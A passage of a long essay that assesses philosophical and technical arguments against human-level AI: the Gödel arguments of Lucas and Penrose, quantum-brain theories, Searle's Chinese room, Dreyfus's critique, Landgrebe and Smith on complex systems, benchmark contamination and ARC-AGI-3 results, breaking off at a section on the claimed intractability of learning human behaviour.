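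Today's networks could be in the same position as pigs. Training improves them through small adjustments within a fixed design, and the intelligence of brains doesn't guarantee that this design can reach human-level AI. But that would be a method limit, and engineers, unlike evolution, can scrap a design and start on a different one.

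## Arguments from Gödel's theorem and from understanding

Brains show that matter can think, but it doesn't follow that computers can. A famous argument that they can't comes from mathematical logic. In 1931 Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent set of rules strong enough for simple arithmetic cannot prove some truths about numbers. In *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, the Oxford philosopher Lucas (1961) concluded that for any computer there is a truth that a person can see but the computer cannot prove. That would be a barrier in principle to human-level AI, at least on ordinary computers. In 1980 John Searle used his equally famous Chinese room thought experiment to argue that a computer could behave exactly as a person does and still understand nothing.

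### How a sentence can refer to its own proof

Gödel's theorem is about formal proofs. Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, credits the mathematician David Hilbert with defining a proof as a list of statements in which each statement B either is an axiom or follows from two earlier statements, A and "A implies B". A formal system consists of axioms and rules of this kind, so a computer can check any proof in it line by line.

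Gödel found a way to turn sentences about proofs into sentences about numbers. He gave every formula a code number, much as a computer stores text as digits, so "This list is a proof of that formula" becomes a complicated but ordinary statement of arithmetic. A template with a blank can then be used to make a sentence that refers to itself. For a formal system F, the template is "If you put the code number of template ___ into that template's own blank, the result has no proof in F." This template has a code number too. Putting that number into the blank produces a sentence about the result of that same substitution, which is the sentence itself. Logicians call this sentence G, and it means "G has no proof in F".

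Suppose F is consistent, meaning that it never proves both a statement and its negation. If F could prove G, it could also prove that G has a proof, because checking a proof is only arithmetic. But "G has a proof" is the negation of G, so F would be inconsistent. A consistent F therefore cannot prove G, and since that is what G means, G is true. G can be added to the axioms, but the enlarged system has an unprovable sentence of its own. Gödel's second theorem shows that a consistent F also cannot prove its own consistency.

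### Lucas's argument

Lucas reasons as follows:

1. A machine has a finite number of built-in assumptions and kinds of operation. One can write them down as the axioms and rules of a formal system, and whatever the machine can produce as true is a theorem of that system.
2. If the system is consistent and can do simple arithmetic, it has a Gödel sentence, which the machine cannot produce as true.
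3. A person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that the sentence is true.
4. So the person is not that machine, nor any other.

He compares the dispute to a game in which his opponent first specifies a machine and he then finds its Gödel sentence. The opponent can add that sentence to the machine, but the new machine has a Gödel sentence of its own. Building in a routine that keeps adding Gödel sentences forever doesn't help either, because a finite rule has to generate them, and the system that includes this rule also has a Gödel sentence.

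Alan Turing had already considered this argument in 1950. He thought that each success would be a "petty triumph" over one machine, and that nobody could triumph over all machines at once. He also noted that people had asserted without proof that human minds are free of such limits. Lucas answers that he is asking only whether minds and machines are the same, not whether minds are superior, and that one difference is enough to settle that. This answers Turing's first objection but not his second, because there is a difference only if people can do what the machine cannot.

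Even if the argument were sound, it would be a strange obstacle to human-level AI. Lucas admits that the question the machine fails on is trivial, and he expects machines to outdo people in many other ways. He also allows that engineers might one day build something so complicated that it answers its own Gödel question correctly, but he would then say that they had created a mind and that it was no longer a machine "within the meaning of the act". That distinction has no bearing on whether AI can do a lawyer's job.

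### Whether people know that they are consistent

The weakest step is the claim that a person can see that the Gödel sentence G is true. Gödel proved only that if the formal system F is consistent, then G is true. F can prove that conditional too, as Chalmers (1995) points out in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*. A person gets further than F only by knowing that F is consistent, and if F is as complicated as a brain, there is no reason to think that anyone could know this.

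Lucas replies that people may reasonably assert their own consistency without a formal proof, because they have to assume it to think at all and are determined to remove any contradiction they find. But a determination to correct errors doesn't show that none are left. His own example of naive set theory counts against him, since it seemed like common sense until logicians derived a contradiction from it.

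Turing told the London Mathematical Society in 1947 that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent." Putnam later suggested to Lucas that people might be inconsistent machines, in which case Gödel's theorem wouldn't apply to them. Lucas objects that everything is provable in an inconsistent system, while people don't assert everything. In standard logic everything does follow from a contradiction, but a machine needn't draw every conclusion that follows from its assertions. A language model, for example, runs on arithmetic that follows exact rules, yet it can contradict itself from one conversation to the next without going on to assert that 0 equals 1. The sentences it writes are not the theorems of any consistent system, so Gödel's theorem doesn't limit them.

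A recent theorem shows how much depends on the assumption of infallibility. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, consider an AI system, A, that reports whether programs always stop and may abstain when unsure. They adapt Turing's halting-problem proof with a program that runs for ever only if A reports that the program always stops. If A never makes a false claim, it cannot report this, so the program stops. Anyone who trusts A to be accurate can follow this reasoning and solve a problem that A cannot.

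Panigrahy and Sharan show that no system can be accurate, trusted and at least as good as people on every problem. Matching people on every problem is a severe requirement, and the person's advantage comes entirely from taking the system's accuracy for granted. They don't claim to separate people from all possible AI, and they leave room for useful systems under looser definitions. Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, a survey that assumes from the start that intelligent behaviour is computable, similarly class Gödel's and Turing's theorems as limits on perfect certainty.

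### Penrose's versions

Roger Penrose revived the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and reworked it in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). He applied it to the methods of proof that mathematicians share, rather than to one person's mind. In 1989 he argued that these methods cannot be an algorithm too obscure for anyone to check, because mathematicians accept a step only when they can see that it is right. If they were using an algorithm, he reasoned, they could see that it was sound, meaning that it proved only truths. They could then see that its Gödel sentence was true, which the algorithm could not prove.

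But every step of a written proof can be obvious even if nobody can follow the workings of the brain that thought of it. Chalmers adds that a computer model of a brain wouldn't look like a tidy list of axioms and rules. It would process a statement and eventually output yes or no, and no one could tell by inspecting the model whether its answers were always right.

In a reply to nine critics, Penrose (1996) accepts that mathematicians might be following an unknowable algorithm but finds the idea far-fetched. Our ancestors' survival didn't depend on advanced mathematics, so he thinks natural selection more likely favoured a general, non-computable ability to understand. He also argues that even if a robot's finished program were too complicated to grasp, its builders would know the procedures that produced it, and he explicitly includes artificial neural networks. This describes today's systems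 fairly well, since engineers know the training procedure and can read every weight. But as people who train language models know, understanding how a system was produced doesn't establish that everything it asserts is true.

Penrose doesn't think ordinary mistakes undermine his argument, because mathematicians can correct them and he is interested in what people can prove in principle. He concedes that it may seem "not unreasonable" for real mathematicians to be computational even though the ideal they strive for is not, but asks how they could then recognise that ideal at all. The concession is enough to leave human-level AI possible, since a machine only has to match real mathematicians.

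His 1994 book also contains a new argument, which doesn't require anyone to inspect an algorithm and find it sound. Suppose a system F covers every method of proof open to people, and call this assumption "I am F". Since mathematicians trust their methods, F must be sound. F′, which is F plus the assumption "I am F", must then be sound too. The Gödel sentence of F′ is therefore true, and F′ cannot prove it. But the mathematician has just derived that sentence from the assumption "I am F", and F′ includes both that assumption and all the mathematician's methods, so F′ should be able to prove it. The contradiction is supposed to show that no system covers every method of proof open to people.

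Chalmers thinks this version is much better than its predecessors, but he traces the contradiction to a different source. Any reasoner who is certain of her own consistency will contradict herself when she considers the sentence "You do not believe this sentence." She can work out that if she believed it, she would also believe that she believed it, and would contradict herself. She is sure that she never does that, so she concludes that she doesn't believe the sentence. That makes it true, so now she believes it, and she has contradicted herself. This would happen whether or not she was a computer, because the contradiction comes from her certainty about her own consistency, which Penrose's argument also needs.

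Penrose answers that the mathematician should be certain only about statements that a particular program never stops, and the troublesome sentence isn't one of those. He describes a reasoner that believes such a statement exactly when it is true, and that can trust itself without contradiction. The example works, but only because Penrose stipulates that the reasoner is always right, and mathematicians have no such guarantee.

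The check for arguments that prove too much also applies here. The roboticist Hans Moravec offered the sentence "Penrose must err to believe this sentence." Everyone except Penrose can accept it without error, and nobody concludes that Penrose has less than a human mind. Penrose calls such sentences a travesty of his argument, which is about mathematicians in general. His complaint is reasonable, but it doesn't defend Lucas's argument, which does set one person against one machine.

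### Quantum physics in the brain

If mathematicians do something that no algorithm can do, and brains obey the laws of physics, then some physical process must be non-computable. Penrose looks for it in quantum collapse. A very small object can be in a superposition, a combination of two states, until it collapses into one of them. He proposes that gravity causes the collapse after a time of roughly *ħ*/*E*, where *ħ* is Planck's constant divided by 2π and *E* measures the gravitational difference between the two states. The larger the difference, the shorter the superposition lasts. Penrose expects the full theory of collapse to be non-computable, and admits that nobody has discovered it yet.

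Penrose and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff place this process in microtubules, protein tubes that act as scaffolding and transport tracks inside cells. They defended their model against the philosophers Rick Grush and Patricia Churchland. In its usual form, the model requires superpositions that last about a fortieth of a second.

In 2000 the physicist Max Tegmark calculated that these superpositions would be gone long before then. The brain is warm and wet, and every collision with a nearby molecule or ion disturbs a superposition, a process called decoherence. He estimated that a neuron could be both firing and not firing for only about 10^-20 seconds, and that a superposition in a microtubule would last about 10^-13 seconds. Processes in neurons take between a thousandth and a tenth of a second. The microtubule figure is more than a hundred billion times shorter than a fortieth of a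 second.

Hameroff and two physicists replied in 2002 that Tegmark had modelled their theory incorrectly. Their own calculation gave coherence times of 10^-5 to 10^-4 seconds, still at least 250 times too short unless something in the cell shields the microtubules, as they suggested it might.

In 2022 Maaneli Derakhshani, Catalina Curceanu and colleagues used results from a radiation detector under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy to test the simplest model of collapse by gravity, which predicts that matter gives off faint radiation. The detector had picked up too little radiation to fit the model, and they judged a brain theory built on that model highly implausible. Penrose's own version predicts no such radiation, so these results don't rule it out.

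Two results from 2024 were more encouraging for Hameroff. Nathan Babcock, Philip Kurian and colleagues found signs that molecules in microtubules emit ultraviolet light collectively, a quantum effect, at room temperature. Michael Wiest's group gave rats a drug that binds to microtubules, and the rats took about a minute longer to pass out under an anaesthetic gas. But the collective emission lasts far less than a millionth of a second, and the gas could act on microtubules through ordinary chemistry.

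None of these experiments tests whether brains do anything non-computable. Even a clear quantum effect in neurons wouldn't show that they do, since Deutsch's universal quantum computer computes only what a Turing machine can. The case for non-computable physics in the brain therefore rests almost entirely on the argument from Gödel, and Chalmers sees little reason to accept the physics if that argument fails.

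### What the AI proofs of 2026 add

A simpler objection to machine mathematics predates Gödel's theorem. In 1843 Ada Lovelace wrote that Charles Babbage's planned Analytical Engine could do only what people knew how to order it to do. Turing replied in 1950 that machines often surprised him, because people don't foresee everything that follows from their instructions. He had little evidence at the time, but the evidence is far better now.

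De Toffoli and Duede's *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* lists some of AI's recent results in mathematics. In May 2026, AI disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős that had been open for 80 years. OpenAI's proof on the Navier–Stokes problem followed in September, and hundreds more results followed in October. On 20 November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had found with Claude, the AI model made by his employer, Anthropic.

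The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, puts a tight bound on the error in a formula that approximates the number of primes below any limit. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) describes how Alpöge steered the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and how Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Because an expert had a large part in this proof, it is not a clean test of what AI can discover alone. The October results are a cleaner test, because most of the 377 came from a single prompt, according to Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*.

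Alpöge published his proof as 17 million lines of code in the proof language Lean. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it. Dozens of people had compiled the code, two separate tools had confirmed that it proved the right statement, and several independent checkers had verified the steps.

They had reason to be thorough. Breitner (2026) recalls in *Riemann con leche* that AI models had become very good that year at finding bugs in proof checkers, including Lean's own. He wrote a new checker, one of two in the test that come with a proof that they can never accept a false proof. That proof holds "relative to set theory", meaning that it assumes set theory is consistent. Gödel's second theorem makes some such assumption unavoidable, and the mathematicians had no special insight that let them do without it.

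All this is strong evidence against the view that mathematical discovery is beyond machines. It also counts against some of Penrose's predictions about behaviour. He did not believe that a computer-controlled robot could manage "easy-flowing intelligent-sounding dialogue", and he expected that sensitive questioning would usually expose a machine without understanding. Chatbots now manage such dialogue easily, although if one passed the questioning, Penrose could always say that the questions were not "sensitive enough".

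This doesn't affect the logical argument, however. The Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to the claim that a certain program never stops (Adam Yedidia and Scott Aaronson described a suitable Turing machine with 5,372 states in 2016), so it is the kind of statement that Penrose had in mind. Gödel's theorem rules out a formal system's proving its own Gödel sentence or others that would imply it, but doesn't prevent the system from proving any number of other statements of this kind. Alpöge's proof shows that the Riemann hypothesis follows from fixed axioms by fixed rules, so nobody had to go beyond a formal system to reach it. Even if computers proved every conjecture mathematicians have named, Lucas could still specify a sentence that they had missed. The reason to reject his argument is the gap in its reasoning about consistency, which doesn't depend on what computers have proved.

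Lucas and Penrose imagine a person who sees a truth that the machine can't reach. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis reverses this in one respect, because in November 2026 mathematicians accepted the result on the strength of machine checking, before they could follow the reasons. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, puts the written argument at 60,000 pages. De Toffoli and Duede hold that a real proof has to give people insight, which this one has not yet done. That dispute is about what mathematicians want from proofs, and it doesn't affect whether the hypothesis is true or whether Claude helped to establish it.

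### Searle's Chinese room

Searle's argument was also about understanding. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), he imagined himself locked in a room with boxes of Chinese characters and a rulebook in English. He knows no Chinese. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese, and he looks up the shapes, follows the rules and passes back other shapes. Even if the rulebook is so good that native speakers can't tell his answers from their own, he still doesn't understand a word. Yet he is doing everything a computer does when it runs a program, so Searle concluded that running a program cannot be enough for understanding.

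Many critics reply that Searle is only one component of the room, like the processor in a computer, and that the whole system understands Chinese. He answered that he could memorise the rulebook and do all the work in his head. He would then be the whole system, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. His critics can reply that a second mind, which does understand it, would be running in his head without his knowledge. That sounds odd, but so does the rest of the thought experiment. A language model with 100 billion weights performs around 200 billion additions and multiplications for each word it produces, and a person doing one per second would need more than 6,000 years per word. It is hard to know how far to trust anyone's intuition about what such a process would understand.

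Applying the same reasoning to a brain also weakens Searle's argument. No single neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain understands Chinese, so one part's failure to understand doesn't show that the whole fails to understand. Searle attributed the brain's understanding to causal powers that its biology has and programs lack. He never specified those powers in enough detail for anyone to test whether a chip has them.

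Turing had answered a similar objection from the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson, who would not accept that a machine equalled a brain until it could write a sonnet because of emotions it had felt. Turing replied that on this view the only way to be sure that a machine thinks is to be the machine. The same is true of other people, and we normally rely on "the polite convention that everyone thinks". Searle rejected this sort of reply because he was asking what understanding is, not how we detect it in others.

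Even if Searle is right about understanding, his argument does not establish a limit on what computers can do. His thought experiment assumes that the room's answers are as good as a native speaker's, so it cannot show that such answers are beyond a computer. A machine could do every job that people do by following rules, as the room does, and his conclusion would still hold. He also did not think that only living things could understand. He regarded the brain as a machine, and thought that an artificial machine with the same causal powers would also think.

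Bui (2025), in *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks*, draws on the Chinese room, among much else, to argue that neural networks are structurally incapable of "genuine understanding", and concludes that they cannot produce AGI at any scale. If AGI means doing people's cognitive work, that conclusion also requires that some of the work cannot be done without understanding in Searle's sense. The Chinese room does not support this premise, because the man in the room does the work without understanding. People who use the Chinese room against AGI tend to overlook this.

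## The argument that human behaviour cannot be modelled

Searle assumed a rulebook that could answer any question in Chinese. Fifteen years earlier, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had argued that nobody could write one. The RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, had asked him to assess its work on AI. Dreyfus (1965), in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, compared the field to attempts to turn lead into gold.

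Dreyfus could cite many failed promises. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of AI's founders, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. Three years later, a program Simon had helped write lost to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves. Another researcher claimed that a program had found a geometry proof the greatest mathematicians had missed for 2,000 years, but Dreyfus traced the proof to Pappus of Alexandria, around 300 AD.

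### Rules that nobody could write

Dreyfus thought these failures had a common cause. The programs of his time could use only facts and rules that somebody had made explicit, and there is no complete list of those for everyday life. Someone betting on a horse looks at its age, jockey and record, but the race may depend on something less obvious, such as the horse's allergy to goldenrod or a recent quarrel between the jockey and the owner. A program would never finish checking every such possibility, but if it ignored them all, it would sometimes miss the fact that matters. A second program could pick out the relevant facts, but it would need its own rules about relevance, and choosing those rules might require a third program.

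Language raised a similar problem. A word's meaning depends on the words around it, whose meanings depend on it in turn, so a program that must settle each meaning before using it can't settle any. Dreyfus believed that people manage because they can leave a meaning vague until they need it to be precise. He sorted mental work into four areas, and for the one that included ordinary language and riddles, he listed the available kind of program as "None". According to the encyclopedia article *Hubert Dreyfus's views on artificial intelligence*, he applied this to expertise in general in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) and later books, because he thought expertise depended mainly on informal, unconscious processes.

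Dreyfus was right about the AI of his day. No computer beat the world chess champion in a match until 1997. Cyc, a project whose engineers began entering millions of common-sense facts by hand in 1984, never came close to human-level AI. He was less reliable about where the limits were. He wrote of chess that "there will always be games that people can win and machines cannot", although he called this only a practical objection. The machine that won in 1997 overcame it by searching about 200 million positions a second.

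Trained networks changed the question, because nobody has to write their rules. Dreyfus had noted that people learn language from examples, and language models do too. In such a model, each word starts as a provisional list of numbers, which every layer adjusts using the other words read so far, so the model can use a word's meaning before it is final. Dreyfus also quoted Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, who suspected that translation might need a computer whose parts did not perform simple, easily described functions. Dreyfus concluded that such a machine could not be digital, but trained networks fit Shannon's description rather well and run on digital chips.

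Dreyfus admitted that a digital computer could in principle simulate any physical system that processes information, including a brain, but he thought this was impossible in practice. He had found a limit of a particular method. Two AI researchers had written in 1963 that nobody had demonstrated "an insurmountable hurdle" between their programs and human intelligence. Dreyfus replied by imagining a fifteenth-century alchemist who says the same about the philosopher's stone. This is a good reply to anyone who treats the lack of an impossibility proof as a reason to carry on with the same method. But as Dreyfus pointed out, people did eventually get gold from lead, so the alchemist was wrong only about how to do it.

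In the 1992 edition of his book, Dreyfus accepted that neural networks avoided his objection to rules. He still doubted that they would generalise from examples as people do unless they had human bodies and needs.

### Complex systems and ergodicity

A mathematician and a philosopher have since turned this doubt about generalising into a claim of impossibility. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, defend the argument of a book they first published in 2022, which goes roughly like this:

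1. Human intelligence is the product of a complex system, the human organism in its natural and social surroundings.
2. Complex systems are non-ergodic, among other things, and nobody can obtain an adequate mathematical model of one.
3. Computers run algorithms, and algorithms implement mathematical models.
4. So no computer can reproduce the behaviour of human intelligence.

Both men are materialists, so they don't claim that the mind is more than the organism. They don't think faster computers would help either, because they argue that nobody can produce the right model to run on them. They use "complex system" to mean something like an animal, a market or the weather. Such a system takes in energy from outside, gains and loses parts, and acts differently in different contexts, and a tiny change at the start can make a huge difference later. They contrast this with a "logic system", such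 as an engineered device, whose behaviour people can predict from equations.

A process is ergodic if the average over time for one case equals the average over all cases at one moment. One person who rolls a die a million times gets an average of about 3.5, and so do a million people who roll once each. For a quantity *X*(*t*) that changes over time, the condition is

lim (*T* → ∞) (1/*T*) ∫₀ᵀ *X*(*t*) d*t* = E[*X*],

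where E[*X*] is the average over all cases.

Landgrebe and Smith borrow an example of a non-ergodic process from the physicist Ole Peters. A gambler starts with $100, and in each round a fair coin toss multiplies her money by either 1.5 or 0.6. The average of the two multipliers is 1.05, so the average wealth of a large crowd of gamblers grows by 5% a round. But a gambler who wins once and loses once ends up with $90, so the typical gambler loses about 5% a round. After 100 rounds, a gambler with 50 wins and 50 losses would have 52 cents, while the average would be about $13,000 because a few extremely lucky people would hold nearly all the money.

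This process is non-ergodic but very easy to model. A few lines of arithmetic give the chance of every outcome, including the roughly 14% chance that a gambler is ahead after 100 rounds. Someone who watched a single gambler for long enough could work out both multipliers and their odds. Landgrebe and Smith accept that the example is simple and say it doesn't generalise to real complex systems. If so, the difficulty must come from other features of those systems, such as their changing parts, and non-ergodicity alone doesn't make a process impossible to model.

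Training a neural network makes its average error small on a set of examples. Statisticians can guarantee a small error on new cases too, but only if those cases come from the same distribution, meaning that each kind of case turns up as often as it did in training. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human life keeps producing cases from outside the training distribution, and that the guarantee therefore never applies.

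A changing distribution is a real problem, but it is different from non-ergodicity. Suppose someone picks one of two differently weighted coins at random and tosses it for ever. The process is non-ergodic because the long-run share of heads depends on which coin was picked, yet the odds of each toss never change and a learner can soon tell which coin is in use. A learner can also succeed without a guarantee of success. A doctor who moves from Oslo to Lagos meets a different mix of diseases, and no theorem guarantees that her error rate will stay low, but she can still treat patients competently.

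Landgrebe and Smith also answer two arguments that human behaviour can be modelled. The first is a theorem that a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded range as closely as anyone likes. They reply, correctly, that the theorem assumes a fixed function and doesn't show that training will find the right network. The second is Deutsch's principle that a universal computer could simulate any finite physical system. They reply that even if the principle is true, simulating the brain would require knowing the starting state of roughly 10^26 interacting particles, which nobody can measure.

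But they say they don't claim a complex system's dynamics would be "uncomputable once known". So the obstacle they describe is a lack of knowledge, which would rule out AGI only if every way of building it required that knowledge. They add that even an exact simulation of a brain would follow just one path of a non-ergodic system, and so couldn't forecast an open environment. Every living person also follows just one such path and can't make those forecasts either.

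### Whether coping requires a model

The philosopher Jonathan Simon, in *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?*, reconstructs two arguments from the book. The first is about how people cope with the world:

1. No computer can adequately model certain complex systems.
2. People cope with such systems.
3. If brains were computers, people could cope with these systems only by adequately modelling them.
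4. So brains are not computers.

"Adequately" means accurately enough for the purpose. Simon grants the first premise for the sake of argument but shows that it is less sweeping than it sounds. The equations for several bodies moving under each other's gravity generally have no exact solution, yet NASA's approximations were good enough to hit an asteroid 160 metres across from seven million miles away and change its path. No such approximation exists for the stock market or for whether it will rain on a given street at three o'clock a month from now.

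The argument fails because "cope" can mean two things. If it means doing as well as someone who had an adequate model, people don't cope. They can't predict next month's weather, so they pack both suntan lotion and an umbrella. They lose their savings on shares and accidentally offend their friends. If "cope" just means muddling through, people do cope, but nobody has shown that a computer would need an adequate model to do the same, since it could also use rules of thumb. Landgrebe and Smith have since denied that the coping argument is theirs, but still maintain that complex systems can't be modelled.

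Simon's second reconstruction is about copying the brain:

1. No computer can adequately model certain complex systems.
2. Brains are among those systems.
3. A computer cannot faithfully emulate what it cannot adequately model.
4. If a computer cannot faithfully emulate a brain, the brain is not a computer.
5. So brains are not computers.

Simon grants the second premise too, though he notes that it is still unclear whether brains are chaotic when they make decisions. He answers the next two premises by distinguishing between emulating a particular brain and emulating a brain of that type. Nobody can predict exactly which houses a hurricane will hit, but a model can still produce a hurricane that behaves like real ones. Similarly, nobody could predict an artificial network's every choice without knowing its exact weights, yet the network runs on a computer. The argument therefore doesn't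 show that a computer can't produce something with human-level intelligence. Simon compares this to the drum machines of the 1980s, which musicians used to make music even though the machines couldn't reproduce a human drummer's tiny variations in timing.

Both reconstructions also fail to show that AGI is impossible. Even if brains aren't computers, a computer might do the same work in another way, which is all that Rapaport thinks AGI requires. Landgrebe and Smith say in their book that self-driving cars need the kind of reliability that mathematical proof provides. Rapaport replies that human drivers don't have that reliability, and that it's more sensible to judge the cars by whether they have fewer or less serious accidents. He adds that every model has to leave things out. An animal that tried to track everything around it would be too overwhelmed to act.

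Rapaport also distinguishes two senses in which people "cannot" model complex systems. It might mean that no known mathematics is adequate, or that no possible mathematics could be. Landgrebe and Smith need the second sense, and they compare AGI to a perpetual motion machine. Rapaport argues that their evidence supports only the first. They offer no proof like the one for the halting problem, and they rely on the authority of physicists such as Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg for the claim that the necessary revolution in mathematics will never come. In their 2026 paper they write that they "do not think" the human mind can create such mathematics, even with the help of algorithms that people design. This is an opinion about future mathematicians, and events this year have made confidence in it harder to justify.

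The check for arguments that prove too much is useful here, because machines have handled complex surroundings for centuries. In 1788 James Watt fitted a steam engine with a governor, a pair of spinning balls that swing outward as the engine speeds up and partly close the steam valve. The governor is a simple logic system by Landgrebe and Smith's standards, yet it keeps the engine's speed steady while the load changes unpredictably. It has no model of the load and reacts to changes in speed instead of predicting them.

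Driverless cars are a harder case for Landgrebe and Smith, because city traffic has nearly every feature they list and no equation predicts what a cyclist will do next. The AGI Society cites safety research by Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities. Waymo's researchers compared 56.7 million miles of driving with human benchmarks and found 85% fewer crashes involving serious injury. The researchers work for the company, its cars keep to areas it has mapped, and staff can advise a car that gets stuck. Even so, the cars cope with pedestrians and road works without a complete model of either. Landgrebe and Smith could rightly answer that driving is one narrow task, but they would then need to explain why machines can cope with complexity in one task and never across the full range.

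### Leaked tests and ARC-AGI-3

Landgrebe and Smith also argue that the test scores behind claims of AGI are unreliable, and much of their evidence is good. SWE-bench Verified is a set of real programming problems from public code repositories, on which the best models scored about 80%. OpenAI stopped reporting results on it in February 2026, after checking 138 problems that a strong model kept failing and finding serious flaws in 59.4% of them, including tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that models from several companies could reproduce some of the reference solutions from memory, which usually means that the answers were in the training data, a problem called contamination. Leading models at first scored only about 23% on SWE-bench Pro, which uses private code, though Landgrebe and Smith point out that its problems are also harder.

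Leaked answers make a model look better than it is, while tests that reject correct work make it look worse. Some companies have also privately tested many versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors vote for the better of two answers, and published only the best result. Landgrebe and Smith see this as a case of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target.

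The launch of Astra in September provided more examples. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that *Fortune* found five figures in OpenAI's announcement that had changed after publication. The hallucination rate given for Astra, for instance, was changed from 4.2% to 2% and back.

Landgrebe and Smith concede that none of this proves their thesis that no machine will ever achieve AGI. A machine may have an ability that a flawed test can't establish. But they predict that if developers keep a test's material out of training and continually renew it, machines will fail the test, because they think machines can't handle sequences of tokens (the pieces of text that a language model reads and writes) that never appeared in their training data. The mathematics of 2026 already counts against this, since nobody could have put an undiscovered proof into the training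 data.

ARC-AGI-3 comes closer to the sort of test they describe. It consists of turn-based games without instructions, in which a player must find out by experiment what the controls do, what counts as winning and how to win. ARC Prize, the foundation that makes it, tried the games on about 500 members of the public, and people can solve all of them. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) explains that, for the earlier versions, the foundation reports top scores only on tasks it withholds from the public, to limit contamination.

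Scores on the hidden games rose quickly. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 scored 0.18% earlier in 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol, a later OpenAI model, scored 7.8%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two scores for Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%. OpenAI highlighted the higher one in its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*.

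The same model produced both scores, but through different harnesses, the software that connects a model to the test. In ARC Prize's standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote. The other harness used OpenAI's features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and to compress long conversations. ARC Prize ran both harnesses at several levels of reasoning effort.

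| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness with OpenAI's memory features |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Most of the gap therefore comes from memory. In the standard harness, Astra was like a person who forgets everything between turns except what is on a notepad. TNW rightly objects to comparing Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. Sol used the standard harness, so the fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7%. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the standard harness. But Landgrebe and Smith's claim is about all machines, so a model with memory software is a fair test of it, and even 62.7% is far from failure.

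With the memory features and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected this kind of efficiency to continue to distinguish people from AI. Astra also made up its own shorthand for recording where objects were and what it planned to do with them.

Contamination is hard to rule out completely. OpenAI could have trained Astra on the public games, which have the same format as the hidden ones, and the hidden games pass through its servers whenever its models play them. But memorised solutions should have helped about as much in either harness, so a leak would not explain the gap between the two scores.

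ARC Prize says that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, and don't represent the open-endedness of the real world. Landgrebe and Smith could reply that each game is a logic system, and they had predicted failure on non-ergodic material. That would defend their prediction but not the reason they gave for it, because Astra worked out the rules of games it had almost certainly never seen.

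## The claimed proof that learning human behaviour is intractable

Landgrebe and Smith compare AGI to a perpetual motion machine, but they have no theorem to support the comparison. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, a group of cognitive scientists and computer scientists, do offer one. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), they set out to prove that making human-like AI by machine learning is intractable, meaning that the time and data it takes grow far too fast as the situations the AI must handle become more complex. They accept, at least for the sake of argument, that thinking is a form of computation, and so that a program with human-level intelligence could exist. But they claim that nobody could find it in a realistic amount of time.

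### What NP-hard means

The proof depends on the idea of an NP-hard problem. One example is 3-SAT, which can be pictured as choosing guests for a party. The host has a list of possible guests and a list of conditions, each with up to three parts joined by "or", such as "Ann comes, or Ben comes, or Carla stays away", and wants to know whether any choice of guests satisfies every condition. The host can easily check a proposed choice by going through the conditions one by one, but finding a choice that works can be much harder, since *n* possible guests allow 2^*n* choices. Ten guests allow 1,024 choices, and 300 allow more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

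A method runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as *n*² or *n*³. Theorists usually count a problem as tractable if some method solves it in polynomial time. NP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions can be checked in polynomial time. 3-SAT is NP-hard because every problem in NP can be translated into guests and conditions in polynomial time, a translation called a reduction. A polynomial-time method for 3-SAT would therefore give one for every problem in NP. Nobody has found such a method or proved that none exists, so it remains unknown whether P (the class of problems solvable in polynomial time) equals NP. In the early 1970s, researchers found that many problems they already thought intractable were as hard as 3-SAT. *Artificial intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024) explains that this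 helped make NP-hardness an accepted sign of intractability.

But a problem can be NP-hard even if many of its cases are easy. If every condition on the list includes "Ann comes", the host can satisfy them all by inviting Ann. If each condition mentions only two guests, a quick method works for lists of any length. The host supposes that Ann comes and works out what follows. The condition "Ann stays away or Ben comes" then forces Ben to come, which may force someone else to stay away, and so on. If the chain ends without a contradiction, the host keeps those choices and moves on to the remaining guests. Otherwise the host supposes that Ann stays away, and if that also leads to a contradiction, no choice of guests works.

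### Dr. Ingenia's task

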